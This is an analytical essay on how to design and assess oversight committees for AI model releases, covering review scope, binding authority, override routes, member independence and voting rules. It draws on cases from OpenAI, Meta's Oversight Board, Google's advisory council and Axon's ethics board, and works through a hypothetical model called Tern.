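An earlier episode involved a safety committee that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an account of his brief removal in 2023, says Altman told the board of directors that the committee had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman had not told the board. The Indian test is a useful example for drafting a trigger for review, because a company can easily persuade itself that a trial in one country isn't a release.

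Better-drafted rules can make these failures less likely. Someone outside the product team should decide in writing whether a case qualifies, and doubtful cases should go to the body by default. The body should receive a copy of every exemption, with the reason and the name of the person who granted it. It should also be able to review cases that nobody has referred to it. A rule that exemptions are valid only in writing would have let Murati ask for the document.

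### Whether the review comes in time

A company can satisfy a clause that requires review "before release" by holding a meeting the evening before. The judge should find out when the company fixed the launch date and when the body received the test results. If the date came first, the members are working to a timetable they did not set.

This seems to be common for people who do such work. Deng, Balayn and colleagues reviewed 161 empirical studies of "responsible AI", the industry's term for work on fairness, safety, privacy and similar concerns, in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026). In many of the studies, staff had to fit their evaluations into timelines set by model developers or product teams, which often left time for only a superficial check. Many also met resistance from their leaders when the work would cost money or delay a launch.

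The review also found that tools and procedures focus on a finished model's outputs and offer less support for earlier choices, such as how to label the training data. Although several studies from 2024 and 2025 describe teams that look for possible bias while still defining the problem, a body that relies on the usual tools will tend to get its information late, even if its charter lets it review earlier decisions.

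For Tern, the committee should see the training plan before the expensive run begins, and the model before staff use it. The company could also agree not to announce a launch date until the committee has said how long it needs for its review.

### What review boards look at in practice

Detailed evidence on working review bodies is scarce. The closest study, *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024), mostly concerns organisations other than the leading AI developers. The researchers contacted 35 people who work with AI or data science and interviewed 17 of them between July and September 2023. Eight worked in industry, and three each in universities, government and non-profit organisations. The interviews were anonymous, lasted 30 to 60 minutes and followed a set list of questions. The researchers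 then sorted the answers by theme.

Eight of the 17 had a board that reviewed algorithms. Four of these boards were in health care, two in finance, one in government and one at a technology company. Their scope varied a lot:

- Four reviewed every algorithm, and the two finance boards among them adjusted the depth of review to the risk.
- Two reviewed only the documentation.
- The government board chose what to review by risk.
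- One health board reviewed whatever developers asked it to look at.

All four boards that reviewed everything could also decide whether an algorithm went ahead, but only one of the other four could. Eight cases are far too few to establish a pattern, but a link is plausible because an organisation that wants its board to control deployment has reason to have it review everything. The board that reviewed algorithms only when developers asked had no power to decide, so developers could avoid review by not asking, or ask and then ignore the result.

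Several interviewees wanted the board involved from the planning stage, and some boards reviewed a project at several checkpoints during development. Three people described meetings that followed the organisation's release process.

Ten of the 17 interviewees named integration with existing governance as a factor in success, more than named any other factor. Banks already had staff who check financial models for risk, and an algorithm board fitted in alongside them. But an existing committee can have the wrong scope. None of the interviewees thought that an institutional review board, which protects human subjects in research, was enough by itself. These boards review research, often exempt data projects from review, and aren't set up to monitor a tool after its launch.

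Hadley and colleagues caution that their sample was deliberately narrow and that technical staff may not see all of their employer's governance. Only one of the eight boards was at a technology company, so the study is better evidence of what a board can do than of what AI developers do.

Newer research is broader but adds little detail of this kind. Deng and colleagues, whose literature search ran to August 2025, found that more companies were setting up steering committees and oversight boards. Of their 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so there is still much more evidence about what practitioners report than about which arrangements work. In health care, *Health System- and Payer-Level Decision-Making Processes Influencing the Adoption and Sustainability* drew on interviews with health systems and insurers. Several participants implied that AI tools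 for patients went through the same process as other digital tools, with closer attention to risk.

Hospitals in general seem less thorough than the health boards described to Hadley and colleagues. Most American hospitals use predictive models, but only half check them for bias and two-thirds check them for accuracy, according to *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*.

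### Broad scope and the problem of delay

The argument for a narrow charter is that reviews take time. One finance interviewee told Hadley and colleagues that complicated approvals took between two weeks and a month. A health interviewee said that approval for tools that work with electronic health records took more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. Seven of the 17 interviewees said that governance seemed like a burden because it slowed development. Overload can also make the reviews worse, since a committee with forty files will skim most of them, possibly including the one that most needs scrutiny.

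If Tern's committee needed three weeks for each full review and handled one case at a time, the ten decisions under the thorough clause would take 30 weeks of the year. A company racing its competitors would probably not tolerate that for long.

The usual approach is tiered review, in which the charter covers many decisions but the depth of review depends on the risk. The finance boards already worked this way, and low-risk approvals at one of them were almost instant. *The VIBE-HI framework*, a proposal for software that clinicians build with AI, starts with a short form that assigns a proposed tool to a tier within minutes. Each tier has its own required checks, and a register records every tool's tier, purpose, owner and review date. *ONRAMP-AI-VRAR*, a protocol for AI in virtual-reality psychotherapy, requires a practitioner to send a case to an institutional committee if any risk factor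 rises by a point or the overall score passes 8. The committee's checklist includes whether the rules for stopping a session are still intact, so the committee should notice a weakened safeguard even when nobody calls it a major change.

Tern's twelve decisions might divide like this:

| Level of review | Decisions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Full committee | Both flagships, unattended running on company servers, the successor's work on training software, the dropped refusals, the ministry's copy | 6 |
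| Two members, within three days | Staff trial, retrained Tern, browser connection, two-day permission | 4 |
| Entry in a register | Cheaper chips, extra filter | 2 |

The full reviews would now take 18 weeks instead of 30. That is still a lot, and the company might reasonably argue that some reviews should take less than three weeks.

Someone still has to decide which tier an update belongs in, and a team that could once call its update minor can now put it in the bottom tier. Numerical scores help only if someone other than the team checks them. The committee could inspect a few randomly chosen register entries each quarter. It should be free to move any case up a tier, and only the committee should be able to move one down.

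## Testing whether the body's decisions bind

Suppose the committee reviews Tern in time and concludes that the company should not release it. The judge must then find out how that conclusion affects the release. Charters use verbs such as "reviews", "endorses" and "signs off on", which can mean very different powers at different companies. Working out what would happen to Tern if the committee objected, and if it never replied, is more reliable than relying on the verb.

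### A scale of authority

| Level | If the body objects to releasing Tern | If the body stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | The release goes ahead | The release goes ahead |
| Consulted | It goes ahead, though managers had to ask first | It goes ahead once managers have asked |
| Recommends, with a written reply required | It goes ahead, but managers must explain in writing why they disagree | It goes ahead, and managers owe no explanation |
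| Delays | It waits for a fixed period, such as 30 days, and then managers decide | It goes ahead on schedule |
| Vetoes | It stops, unless someone with the right to override steps in | It goes ahead, usually once a deadline passes |
| Must approve | It stops, with the same exception | It stops |

A body is advisory if managers only have to inform it, consult it or answer it. A duty to answer in writing still puts some pressure on managers, because a journalist or a court may read their reasons after a disaster. But the answer has to come before the release to do much good. If the charter gives managers 60 days to reply, they can release a model before they answer.

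A right to delay a release binds managers for a limited time. A thirty-day delay won't stop a determined chief executive, but it gives the body time to take its case to the directors or have an outside tester repeat the experiment. Only a veto or an approval right gives the body binding authority over whether the release happens.

The effect of silence often depends on one word. Compare these clauses:

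- "The company may release a model unless the committee objects within ten working days."
- "The company may not release a model until the committee has approved it in writing."

If the chair is ill and nobody calls a meeting, the company can release Tern on the eleventh working day under the "unless" clause but has to wait under the "until" clause. The judge should also check the back pages of the charter for a sentence under which the committee "is deemed to have approved" a release once a certain period has passed, because that would reduce the committee's right to approve releases to a right to veto them.

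### Research ethics boards and the one-way rule

For decades, American universities and hospitals have generally needed approval from an institutional review board (IRB) to run a federally funded study on people. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution*, the institution's officials may still reject a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one "if it has not been approved by an IRB". The Food and Drug Administration uses nearly identical wording for the research it regulates, according to the eCFR's *Review by institution*.

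The rule is stricter than a ban on overruling the board's refusals, because officials also can't allow a study that the board never discussed or whose file was lost. Officials can still refuse a study for their own reasons, such as cost or embarrassment, so a study needs approval from both them and the board.

Under the rule, Tern's chief executive could cancel a release that the committee had approved, but could not go ahead with one it hadn't approved. It is a useful model for a charter because it leaves managers free to be more cautious than the committee.

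The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection Of Human Subjects* also covers suspending or terminating a board's approval, and an AI company could copy this too. If criminals start using Tern against real hospitals in its second month, a committee whose authority ended on release day can't suspend or terminate its approval. The federal rules also allow a quicker procedure for minimal-risk studies and minor changes to approved research, much like the tiers for Tern's twelve decisions.

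Research boards get much of their power from the government. A university can't amend the federal rules, and the agency that pays for a study can suspend funding if the university breaks them. An AI company that wrote the same one-way rule into an internal policy could delete it a week later.

An approval rule also lets a committee block a project by losing interest in it. The charter can reduce this risk by sending overdue cases to the board of directors. Approving them automatically would also solve the problem, but it would remove the rule's main advantage.

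### Where the power comes from

A veto in a slide deck may have the same wording as a veto in a statute, so an assessor needs to know who can change the rule, who can enforce it and how quickly it could be removed.

| Source of power | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | How quickly it can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Managers, often the chief executive alone | Managers | The same day |
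| Delegation by the directors | The directors, usually by majority vote | The directors | At their next meeting |
| Bylaws | Shareholders, and usually the directors too | Directors, or shareholders in court | Days, if the directors can act alone |
| Certificate of incorporation, the founding document that a company files with the state | Directors and shareholders together | Directors, or shareholders in court | Usually weeks or months |
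| Contract with an outside body | Both parties | The outside body, in court | When the contract ends, or sooner if both agree |
| Trust holding voting rights, as at Anthropic | Whoever the trust's terms name, possibly including the company | The trustees, by replacing directors | Depends on those terms |
| Agreement with a regulator, as OpenAI has with two attorneys general | The regulator and the company together | The regulator | When it expires or the regulator agrees to change it |
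| Statute | The legislature | Regulators and courts | Usually months or years |

The rows describe typical American companies, and a particular company's documents may differ. A source lower in the table isn't always better. A trust may be very hard to abolish but too slow to stop an imminent release, whereas a committee of directors can act at once while its delegation lasts.

A law can also strengthen a company's own commitments. In California, the attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, so a promise that Tern's committee must approve every release is more binding in the framework than in a staff handbook. Tern can still rewrite the framework, but it must publish the new version and justify the change.

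The judge should check which document defines the veto's trigger, as well as which one grants the veto. Bylaws may give a committee a veto over "major releases" while an internal policy defines "major". Managers who can't change the bylaws can then narrow the veto by editing the definition.

### Options for an ethics board

The source of a new body's power is only one of the choices its designer makes. Schuett and colleagues identify five choices and set out the options for each.

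| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Advise the directors, oversee releases and publications, support risk assessments, review risk management, interpret the company's ethics principles, or receive reports from whistleblowers |
| Legal structure | A separate organisation under contract, or a group inside the company; either may have committees |
| Members | How they join and leave, how many there are, their expertise, their hours and their pay |
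| Decisions | The majority and quorum, who may vote, how often the board meets, and whether its decisions bind |
| Resources | Money from the company, a trust or donors; information from managers or the board's own enquiries; outside experts |

Members of an external board can be directors of a separate organisation, work for that organisation under contract, or contract directly with the AI company. Direct contracts look weakest, since the company could remove an awkward member by letting that member's contract lapse. A separate organisation could also serve several AI companies, which would let it build expertise and make it less dependent on any one of them.

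Schuett and colleagues think boards with legally binding powers are likely to be more effective and would make a company's commitment to safety more credible. They also point out that, as with any contract, the board can't physically make the company obey, and the worst legal consequence of disobedience is contractual liability. If Tern's developer would owe $50 million for releasing over the board's objection, but expected to earn $300 million by beating a competitor to market, it might go ahead with the release and pay.

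They consider it very difficult, if not impossible, to make the decisions of an internal board of employees legally binding. A committee of directors can still bind managers, even though no outsider could sue the company over the committee's decisions.

Members of a board with no legal power can still put pressure on the company by objecting publicly or resigning. Employees who threaten to leave and shareholders who campaign can add to that pressure. These methods work only if someone outside the meeting knows about the dispute, so they offer little protection against a risky internal deployment that the members have promised to keep secret.

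Voting rules can undo an otherwise strong power. Schuett and colleagues warn that a high majority or quorum (the minimum number of members needed for a valid vote) could bias a board towards inaction. The effect of inaction depends on whether a release goes ahead unless the board objects or only if the board approves it. Suppose four of the five committee members must agree before the committee can act, and they split three to two against releasing Tern. If the committee has a veto, three votes are too few to use it, and Tern is released. If the company needs the committee's approval, Tern is not released, because only two members support it. Designers who want a high majority should therefore require it for approving a release, not for objecting to one.

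The board also needs the right to call a meeting itself. If only the company can convene it, a veto is of little use in an emergency.

### Ways around a refusal

Almost every refusal has some lawful way around it. The judge should identify each way Tern could still be released after the committee refuses, noting who would have to act, how long it would take and whether anyone outside would hear of it.

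The most direct way to bypass the committee's decision is through the chief executive. A charter may allow this by letting the chief executive "consider" the decision rather than follow it, or make an exception for urgent business needs.

An override by the full board of directors is more defensible because it takes the decision away from the managers who want the launch, but the size of the vote it requires still matters. Suppose a committee refused Tern by four votes to one. Under the equal-majority rule that Schuett and colleagues mention, the board would have to at least match that 80% majority to overrule the committee, which would take eight votes on a board of nine. An ordinary majority rule would require only five.

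Shareholders seldom vote on a particular model, but they elect the directors and can usually change the bylaws. Replacing directors or changing bylaws is slow at a company with thousands of shareholders, but a founder who controls most of the votes can do either alone. The directors know this when they decide whether to back the committee.

A company can avoid openly overriding the committee by replacing members. If the committee voted three to two against releasing Tern, replacing one of the three could reverse the result, and the minutes would then record an approval. Fixed terms and a ban on removing members over their decisions make this harder.

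Managers can also change the standard that the committee applies. Suppose Tern's framework forbids releasing a model if more than 1 in 20 break-in attempts succeed, and 2 in 20 do. The committee has a clear reason to refuse. If managers then raise the limit to 3 in 20, the committee can still veto the release but no longer has grounds to do so. A charter should therefore require the committee's consent to any loosening of the thresholds, or allow it to object even when a model meets them.

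The body's authority depends on the easiest way to get around its decisions. Requiring eight of nine directors to support an override protects the body little if the chief executive can immediately dismiss one of its members. Some overrides may be justified, and the charter can require that these have a recorded vote, written reasons and notice to the committee before the release.

### Meta's Oversight Board

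Meta's Oversight Board is the best available test of a binding arrangement at a technology company, although it rules on social media posts, not AI models. Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the board to review a decision about a post, and Meta can also refer cases. The board's charter (Oversight Board, 2023) makes the resolution of each case binding on Meta unless carrying it out could violate the law. The bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025) give Meta seven days to comply. Meta may check a decision for private information before publication but may not change its substance.

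These documents close several of the usual override routes:

- An amendment to the charter needs the agreement of Meta, a majority of the individual trustees and a majority of the board.
- Meta can amend its own obligations in the bylaws after consultation and with the consent of the managers of the board's company, but removing an authority from the board also requires two-thirds of its members to agree.
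- Trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a decision about content.
- Meta has committed to fund the trust upfront for at least six years and can't take back money it has given.

Meta still has some ways to limit the board's power. It appoints the trustees and decides how much to contribute when the money runs out. It can decline a request for information that it thinks isn't reasonably required, or on legal, privacy or technical grounds, and it decides whether it has the capacity to apply a ruling to identical posts. The trust agreement also uses softer language than the charter. In the Oversight Board Trust's *Deed of Amendment* (2023), Meta commits that its platforms "intend to follow" the board's content decisions. Under the bylaws, the trust agreement prevails over the charter if they conflict. A lawyer might argue that they don't, but the designer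 of a new body should use "must" in both documents.

Meta seems to have followed the Oversight Board's binding rulings on particular posts. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the board's review of its first five years, reports that Meta has kept its promise to honour them. The board is assessing its own success, but it would have little reason to hide a refusal by Meta, and the person whose post was at stake would probably notice one.

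Policy is another matter, because the board can only advise on it. Meta must reply publicly within 60 days, which puts the board at the "written reply" level of the scale. The published figures on compliance look similar but measure different things:

- In its five-year review, the board counts 75% of more than 300 recommendations as implemented.
- The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives 74%, but for "implementation or progress".
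- Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives 80% of 326 recommendations, but includes those whose feasibility Meta had only promised to explore.

Meta's replies of 8 May 2026 give a better idea of what such percentages include. According to its *Oversight Board recommendations* (2026), the company answered seven recommendations that day, mostly about AI-generated content. It accepted none in full and three in part, and was assessing the feasibility of two. Those five would presumably count towards Meta's 80%. Of the other two, Meta described one as work it already did and refused the other, which called for separate rules on AI-generated content.

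Many recommendations also take a long time. In an appendix covering the second half of 2025, Meta tracked 73 recommendations on policy and enforcement and listed 13 as complete. The appendix covers current work, so this isn't a completion rate for all five years. The Oversight Board now asks Meta for proof of implementation, which may be because Meta hasn't always provided it. In an older report, the board rated Meta's response on a proposed audit of automated removals "Not Comprehensive" because Meta had published nothing to show it had done the work.

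In January 2025 Meta dropped several restrictions on insults from its policies, including a rule against calling gay people mentally ill, and stopped scanning proactively for less severe violations. The board criticised the changes in April and made 17 recommendations, according to The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). One was to remove the word "transgenderism" from the hateful conduct policy. In June 2026, almost a year after its first reply, Meta still listed this recommendation as "Assessing Feasibility".

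Meta also asked the board for advice on expanding Community Notes, a system in which users add context to posts (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). By September 2026, Meta was testing the notes in 16 Latin American countries as a possible replacement for professional fact-checkers. The board warned that the notes were not a sufficient replacement and urged Meta to keep both (The Straits Times, 2026, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*), but Meta is free to disregard the warning.

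The Oversight Board's advice can still have large effects. The board asked Meta to stop automatically removing posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", near the name of a person or group that Meta considers dangerous. Meta adopted most of the recommendations. The board found that the daily number of posts containing the word and having over 50,000 views then rose by 19.5%. A binding ruling on one such post would have reached far fewer people.

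Meta has accepted binding decisions on individual posts while keeping control of the rules that govern billions of them. An AI company could similarly let an outside body decide whether Tern may answer a particular hacking question, but only advise on whether to release Tern. If the board declines a case, Meta's decision stands, and Meta may act on its own judgement while an urgent case is pending. That is tolerable for most posts, because Meta can usually restore or remove them later, but it would be a poor rule for publishing a model's weights, which the company could not recall.

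### How much binding power adds

Suppose Tern's developer plans 20 releases over several years, and 5 are dangerous enough that the company should hold them. Its tests flag 4 of the 5. The committee objects to 3, and managers override it once, so the company holds 2.

If the committee's objections were binding, the company would hold back 3 of the 5 dangerous releases. The other 2 would still go out, because the tests missed one and the committee let the other through despite seeing the warning about it.

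The remaining 15 releases should go ahead, but tests and committees also raise false alarms. Suppose the tests flag 3 of these, the committee objects to 2, and managers override one objection.

| | 5 releases the company should hold | 15 releases that should go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by tests | 4 | 3 |
| Committee objects | 3 | 2 |
| Held if managers can override | 2 | 1 |
| Held if the objection binds | 3 | 2 |

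With binding power, the board therefore stops one more dangerous release but also wrongly holds one more safe release. If a dangerous release causes $200 million of harm on average and a wrongful hold costs $40 million, the total loss falls from $640 million to $480 million. A wrongful hold can also hurt people outside the company. Tern's successor might help hospitals find security holes in their networks, and a delay would leave those holes open longer.

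The result depends on how well managers choose what to override. If they overrode only the committee's false alarms, binding power would add nothing except two wrongful holds, and the company would be better off with an advisory body. The case for binding power rests on doubt that managers will choose this well when a launch date is near. One reason for doubt, whatever the managers' character, is that a delay mostly hurts the company, while much of the harm from a break-in falls on the hospital.

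Better tests or a stricter committee would also help. If the tests flagged all 5 dangerous releases and the later stages worked at the same rates, the company would hold back 2.5 on average without any change in the committee's power. If the committee instead objected to every dangerous release that the tests flagged, the figure would be about 2.7. Making the committee's decisions binding does slightly better, at 3, because in this example a larger share of dangerous releases gets through at the override stage than at any other. At a company whose managers rarely overrule the committee, better tests would probably be the better investment.

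### Objections to binding power

Company law puts the directors in charge of a company, so they may breach their duties if they hand important decisions to someone else. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the law may limit how much power a company can transfer. The risk depends a good deal on the design. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, directors can delegate much of their authority to a committee of their own members, and the certificate of incorporation can move some powers away from the directors. A contract that gives power to outsiders is more open to challenge, especially if it covers the company's whole strategy. A narrow power to hold certain releases is easier to defend, since companies routinely sign loan agreements that bar them from selling major assets without the lender's consent. If doubt remains, the company could let a large majority of the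 directors override the body's decisions. The directors would then keep the final say, and the decisions would still bind the managers.

Speed is a more practical worry. Even an expedited case at Meta's Oversight Board can take up to 30 days, and an AI company may want to ship a security fix within hours. The one-way rule for research boards partly addresses this. If only steps that add risk need the committee's approval, managers can withdraw Tern or strengthen its refusals without asking. Tiered review can shorten the wait for minor releases. Full reviews will still take time, and a company that promises otherwise is probably planning to rush its committee.

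Critics can also argue that a binding committee blurs accountability. If Tern causes a disaster, managers will point out that the committee approved it, and the committee will reply that it relied on what managers told it. Schuett and colleagues raise the related concern that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board to do it. A charter can reduce both problems by making managers sign their own statement that the release is safe before the committee considers it, so that they remain accountable even if the committee approves. This safeguard is weaker in practice, because busy people may well sign expecting someone else to check.

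The hardest objection to answer is that teams will withhold information from a committee that can stop their project. An engineer may talk frankly with an adviser about a worrying result but say much less to someone with a veto. Schuett and colleagues note that a company could also delay information or bury it in long documents. In the example of the 20 releases, suppose the committee hears about only 3 of the 5 dangerous ones instead of 4. It would stop 2.25 on average, slightly more than the 2 that the company held when the committee could only advise. If it heard about only 2, it would stop 1.5, fewer than were held under the advisory committee.

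An approval right offers some protection against withheld information, because a committee that suspects it hasn't seen everything can refuse to approve until it has. A committee with only a veto has to find a reason to object before the deadline, which is difficult if someone has hidden the reason. The charter can also give members direct access to test results and the staff who ran the tests, and cancel any approval the company obtained by leaving out an important finding. Even so, the members have to recognise that something is missing.

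## Judging membership, independence and capacity to act

Suppose Tern's developer can't release the model without its committee's approval, and overruling a refusal takes the votes of at least eight of the nine directors. The committee could still approve Tern for bad reasons. Its members might work for the executive who wants the launch, or they might be unable to find out that a server crashed during some of the break-in tests. The judge therefore needs to know who the members are and what information and resources they have.

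### What to check about the members

| Check | Warning sign in Tern's case |
|---|---|
| Expertise | Nobody on the committee has ever defended a computer network |
| Employment | A member reports to the head of product |
| Shareholdings | A member owns shares that will fall if Tern is late |
| Customer ties | A member's security firm is waiting to buy access to Tern |
| Other boards in the group | The members also direct the subsidiary that sells Tern |
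| Appointment and removal | The chief executive can do both alone |
| Term | Members serve one year, and managers decide on renewal |
| Pay | Managers can cut a member's fee after an awkward vote |

Schuett and colleagues expect most boards to benefit from technical, ethical and legal expertise, but no single member needs every skill. They add that although junior people often do the work, directors and senior managers may take senior members more seriously, which matters most when a board can only advise.

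A member's shares in the company can influence them more than their fee does. If delaying a deployment lowers the share price by 5%, a member with $2 million of shares loses $100,000. But a ban on shareholdings would exclude a lot of good candidates, because many experts on the most advanced models own part of a company that builds them. Brundage and colleagues address the same problem in their proposal for auditors, which would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit but let other team members take part if they disclose theirs. An oversight body could apply the stricter rule to voting members and the looser one to its advisers.

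For customer ties, an assessor could use a threshold from other kinds of auditing, where a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees typically counts as a threat to the firm's independence. Seats on other boards in the same group matter when one board is supposed to check another, because an appeal from one to the other achieves little if the same people sit on both. This question arises at OpenAI.

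Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special formation committee will often choose an oversight board's first members better than busy directors would, and that the oversight board will be more independent if it picks later members itself. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice. Renewable terms keep experienced people, but a member who hopes for another term has a reason to please whoever grants it, which is worrying if that is the chief executive rather than the other members.

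Pay is harder to judge. Axon paid members of its ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, or $15,000 in a year with the usual two meetings. Members of Meta's board reportedly receive six-figure sums. A member paid $15,000 loses little by resigning but can't give up weeks of other work to study a model. A larger fee buys more of a member's time but also gives them more to lose, so it should be fixed in advance and preferably paid by a trust.

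### Insiders, outsiders and mixed bodies

An insider here is someone the company employs, and an outsider is someone with no job, shares or significant business there.

Board members from inside the company know the model and can meet at once, but their salaries or next year's budget may depend on the executive who wants the launch. Outside members can object more freely, but they may need a week to learn what the test results refer to.

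Mixed bodies try to get both benefits. In one design, insiders present the evidence and answer questions, then leave before the outsiders vote. In another, both groups vote and a release needs a majority of each. Outsiders can also sit in on research meetings as what Schuett and colleagues call liaisons, so that they would hear about the hacking exercises while the company could still cancel the work. The first design is probably the safest for a model like Tern, as long as the outsiders can question junior engineers without a manager in the room. But it is demanding for the outsiders, who have to decide without the people who understand the model best.

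Many companies will prefer a body on which insiders and outsiders vote together. Anyone assessing its independence then has to read the voting rules closely, because outsiders who hold most of the seats may still be outnumbered at a meeting.

### How four executives can outvote five outsiders

Suppose a body has four executives and five outsiders as members. Five members make a quorum, and a majority of those present can approve a release. All four executives want to release Tern, and all five outsiders oppose it.

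The executives call a meeting for Friday morning, when only one outsider is free. Five people attend, enough for a quorum, and they approve Tern by four votes to one without anyone breaking a rule.

Raising the quorum to seven would still let the four executives outvote the three outsiders they need for a meeting. With a quorum of eight, the vote would tie at four to four and the release would fail, as long as the chair has no casting vote.

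The table below shows the result under several rules if the executives can choose the meeting that suits them best. The last column shows the result when one outsider supports the release.

| Rule for approving a release | All five outsiders oppose | Four oppose, one supports |
|---|---|---|
| Quorum of 5, majority of those present | Approved, 4–1 | Approved, 5–0 |
| Quorum of 7, majority of those present | Approved, 4–3 | Approved, 5–2 |
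| Quorum of 8, majority of those present | Fails, 4–4 | Approved, 5–3 |
| Quorum of 5 that includes 3 outsiders, majority of those present | Approved, 4–3 | Approved, 5–2 |
| Five votes in favour, however many attend | Fails with 4 votes | Approved with 5 votes |
| Quorum of 5, majority of those present and of the outsiders present | Fails | Approved, 5–0 |
| Quorum of 5, majority of those present and at least 3 of the 5 outsiders | Fails | Fails |

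Only the last rule protects the outsiders in both cases. The rule above it is almost identical, but it lets the executives hold a meeting where the only outsider present is the one friendly to them, and that one person counts as a majority of the outsiders present. A charter should therefore require a majority of all the outsiders, including those who are absent.

A high quorum, like a high majority, can backfire if the body has only a veto. With a quorum of seven, the five outsiders can't block Tern unless two executives attend, so the executives can save the release by staying away.

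Notice periods matter for the same reason. Schuett and colleagues quote bylaws that require Meta's Oversight Board to give its members at least eight weeks' notice of an in-person meeting, and two days' notice of a remote one except in an emergency. Two days might be enough to prepare for a short discussion of Tern, but not for a decision that depends on a long file sent with the invitation.

### Google's external council

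On 26 March 2019 Google announced an eight-person Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, said the council would consider difficult questions under the company's AI principles, such as face recognition and fairness. It would meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. The members included a privacy researcher, a philosopher, a former diplomat, the chief executive of a start-up working on automation in energy and defence, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

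Privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti resigned on 30 March, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board*. He said the council wasn't "the right forum" for this work, according to IT Pro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*. On 1 April a group of Google employees published an open letter calling for James's removal. Fortune (2019) quotes them describing James's views as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant". Nearly 2,500 employees signed the petition. Joanna Bryson, another member, added to the controversy by claiming to know something worse about someone else on the council.

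On 4 April Google added a note to its original announcement, saying that the council couldn't function as intended "in the current environment" and that the company was ending it. The council had lasted nine days and never met. In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, James (2019) complained of being treated with hostility.

Bryson (2019), in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC*, lists Google's criteria for choosing members of its ethics council: knowledge that the company lacked, diversity across broad spectrums, a willingness to criticise forcefully, and the ability to listen and change one's mind. In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University observed that Google didn't explain these criteria when it announced the names. In the same article, the investor Ellen Pao faulted Google for not telling the members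 who their colleagues would be, and the philosopher Patrick Lin pointed out that the council had only one philosopher.

Published criteria might not have satisfied the employees, who objected to James's views. A formation committee that consulted staff before announcing any names would at least have learned of their objections while Google could still discuss them privately. Google could then have defended its choice or made a different one.

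We can learn less from the case about advisory status, because the council never gave Google any advice to ignore. Google asked members for little of their time. Bryson expected the council to spend a whole day at its first meeting testing a proposed policy on face recognition, which would have been at least a quarter of the time Google wanted from each member. Several of the experts in MIT Technology Review thought such a group needed real power, and Sam Gregory of the human rights organisation Witness said it must have authority to say no to projects.

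The council's status did affect how easily Google could end it. Google closed it with a note on a blog. A body with its own contract and funding would have survived longer, but Google would have been stuck with a membership that thousands of its employees rejected. Founders need to choose the first members more carefully when a body has stronger legal protection.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon's board lasted much longer and was more useful. Its members were academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials who worked with the company for about four years. They persuaded Axon to keep face recognition off its body cameras and to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media, according to Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022).

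For more than a year the board discussed a drone that could fire a Taser. In May 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a narrow pilot, in which police would use the drone only where it might keep an officer from firing a gun. Policing Project's *ION Takeaways* explains that the majority thought some police agencies couldn't be trusted to enforce their own rules. Because the members knew Axon could go ahead anyway, they also specified safeguards, including a ban on drones that fire autonomously.

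Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones for schools and other public places, a use the board had never reviewed. Members had learned of the plan only that week. The board's chair, Barry Friedman, begged Smith not to go public without consulting the board "as our operating principles required", he later told The Markup for *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). In a unanimous statement, which Axon posted soon after the announcement, members called the decision "deeply regrettable", according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

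Smith denied ignoring the board and said the quarrel proved that it was "not a whitewash". Smith also argued that the public needed to discuss the idea while the shooting was fresh in people's minds. On 6 June nine members resigned. (Reports from the time give the board twelve members, although Schuett and colleagues count eleven.)

Axon paused the project. *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (Barrett, 2022) dates the pause to the day before the resignation statement, while Fronteras Desk dates it to the same day. In his statement, Smith regretted that members had withdrawn, so he evidently knew they were leaving when he issued it. The resignations and the wider outcry probably did more in a weekend to bring about the pause than the 8–4 vote had in several weeks.

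The success was partial. The Markup found that by September 2023 the board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website and the company had bought a maker of military drones. Axon still described armed robots as a long-term opportunity, though it had not shipped a Taser drone. A new advisory council, led by an Axon executive vice president, reviewed "a limited number of products per year." Axon did not publish the council's reports or operating principles.

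The board's best-known success was also temporary. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that can recognise about 7,000 people on a watch list, according to Ada Derana's *AI-powered police body cameras get tested in Canada* (2025). Friedman objected that there had been too little public debate and expert vetting. Smith replied that the pilot was "early-stage field research" and not a product launch, the Daily Herald reports. If an ethics board's charter covered only launches, the board would not review a test described this way.

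Axon seems to have chosen its board members well. They knew the subject, disagreed among themselves, and were willing to resign when the company bypassed them. But good selection couldn't make up for the board's advisory status. When Axon broke its promise to consult the board, the members' only remedy was to resign, which they could do only once.

### Whether the members can do the work

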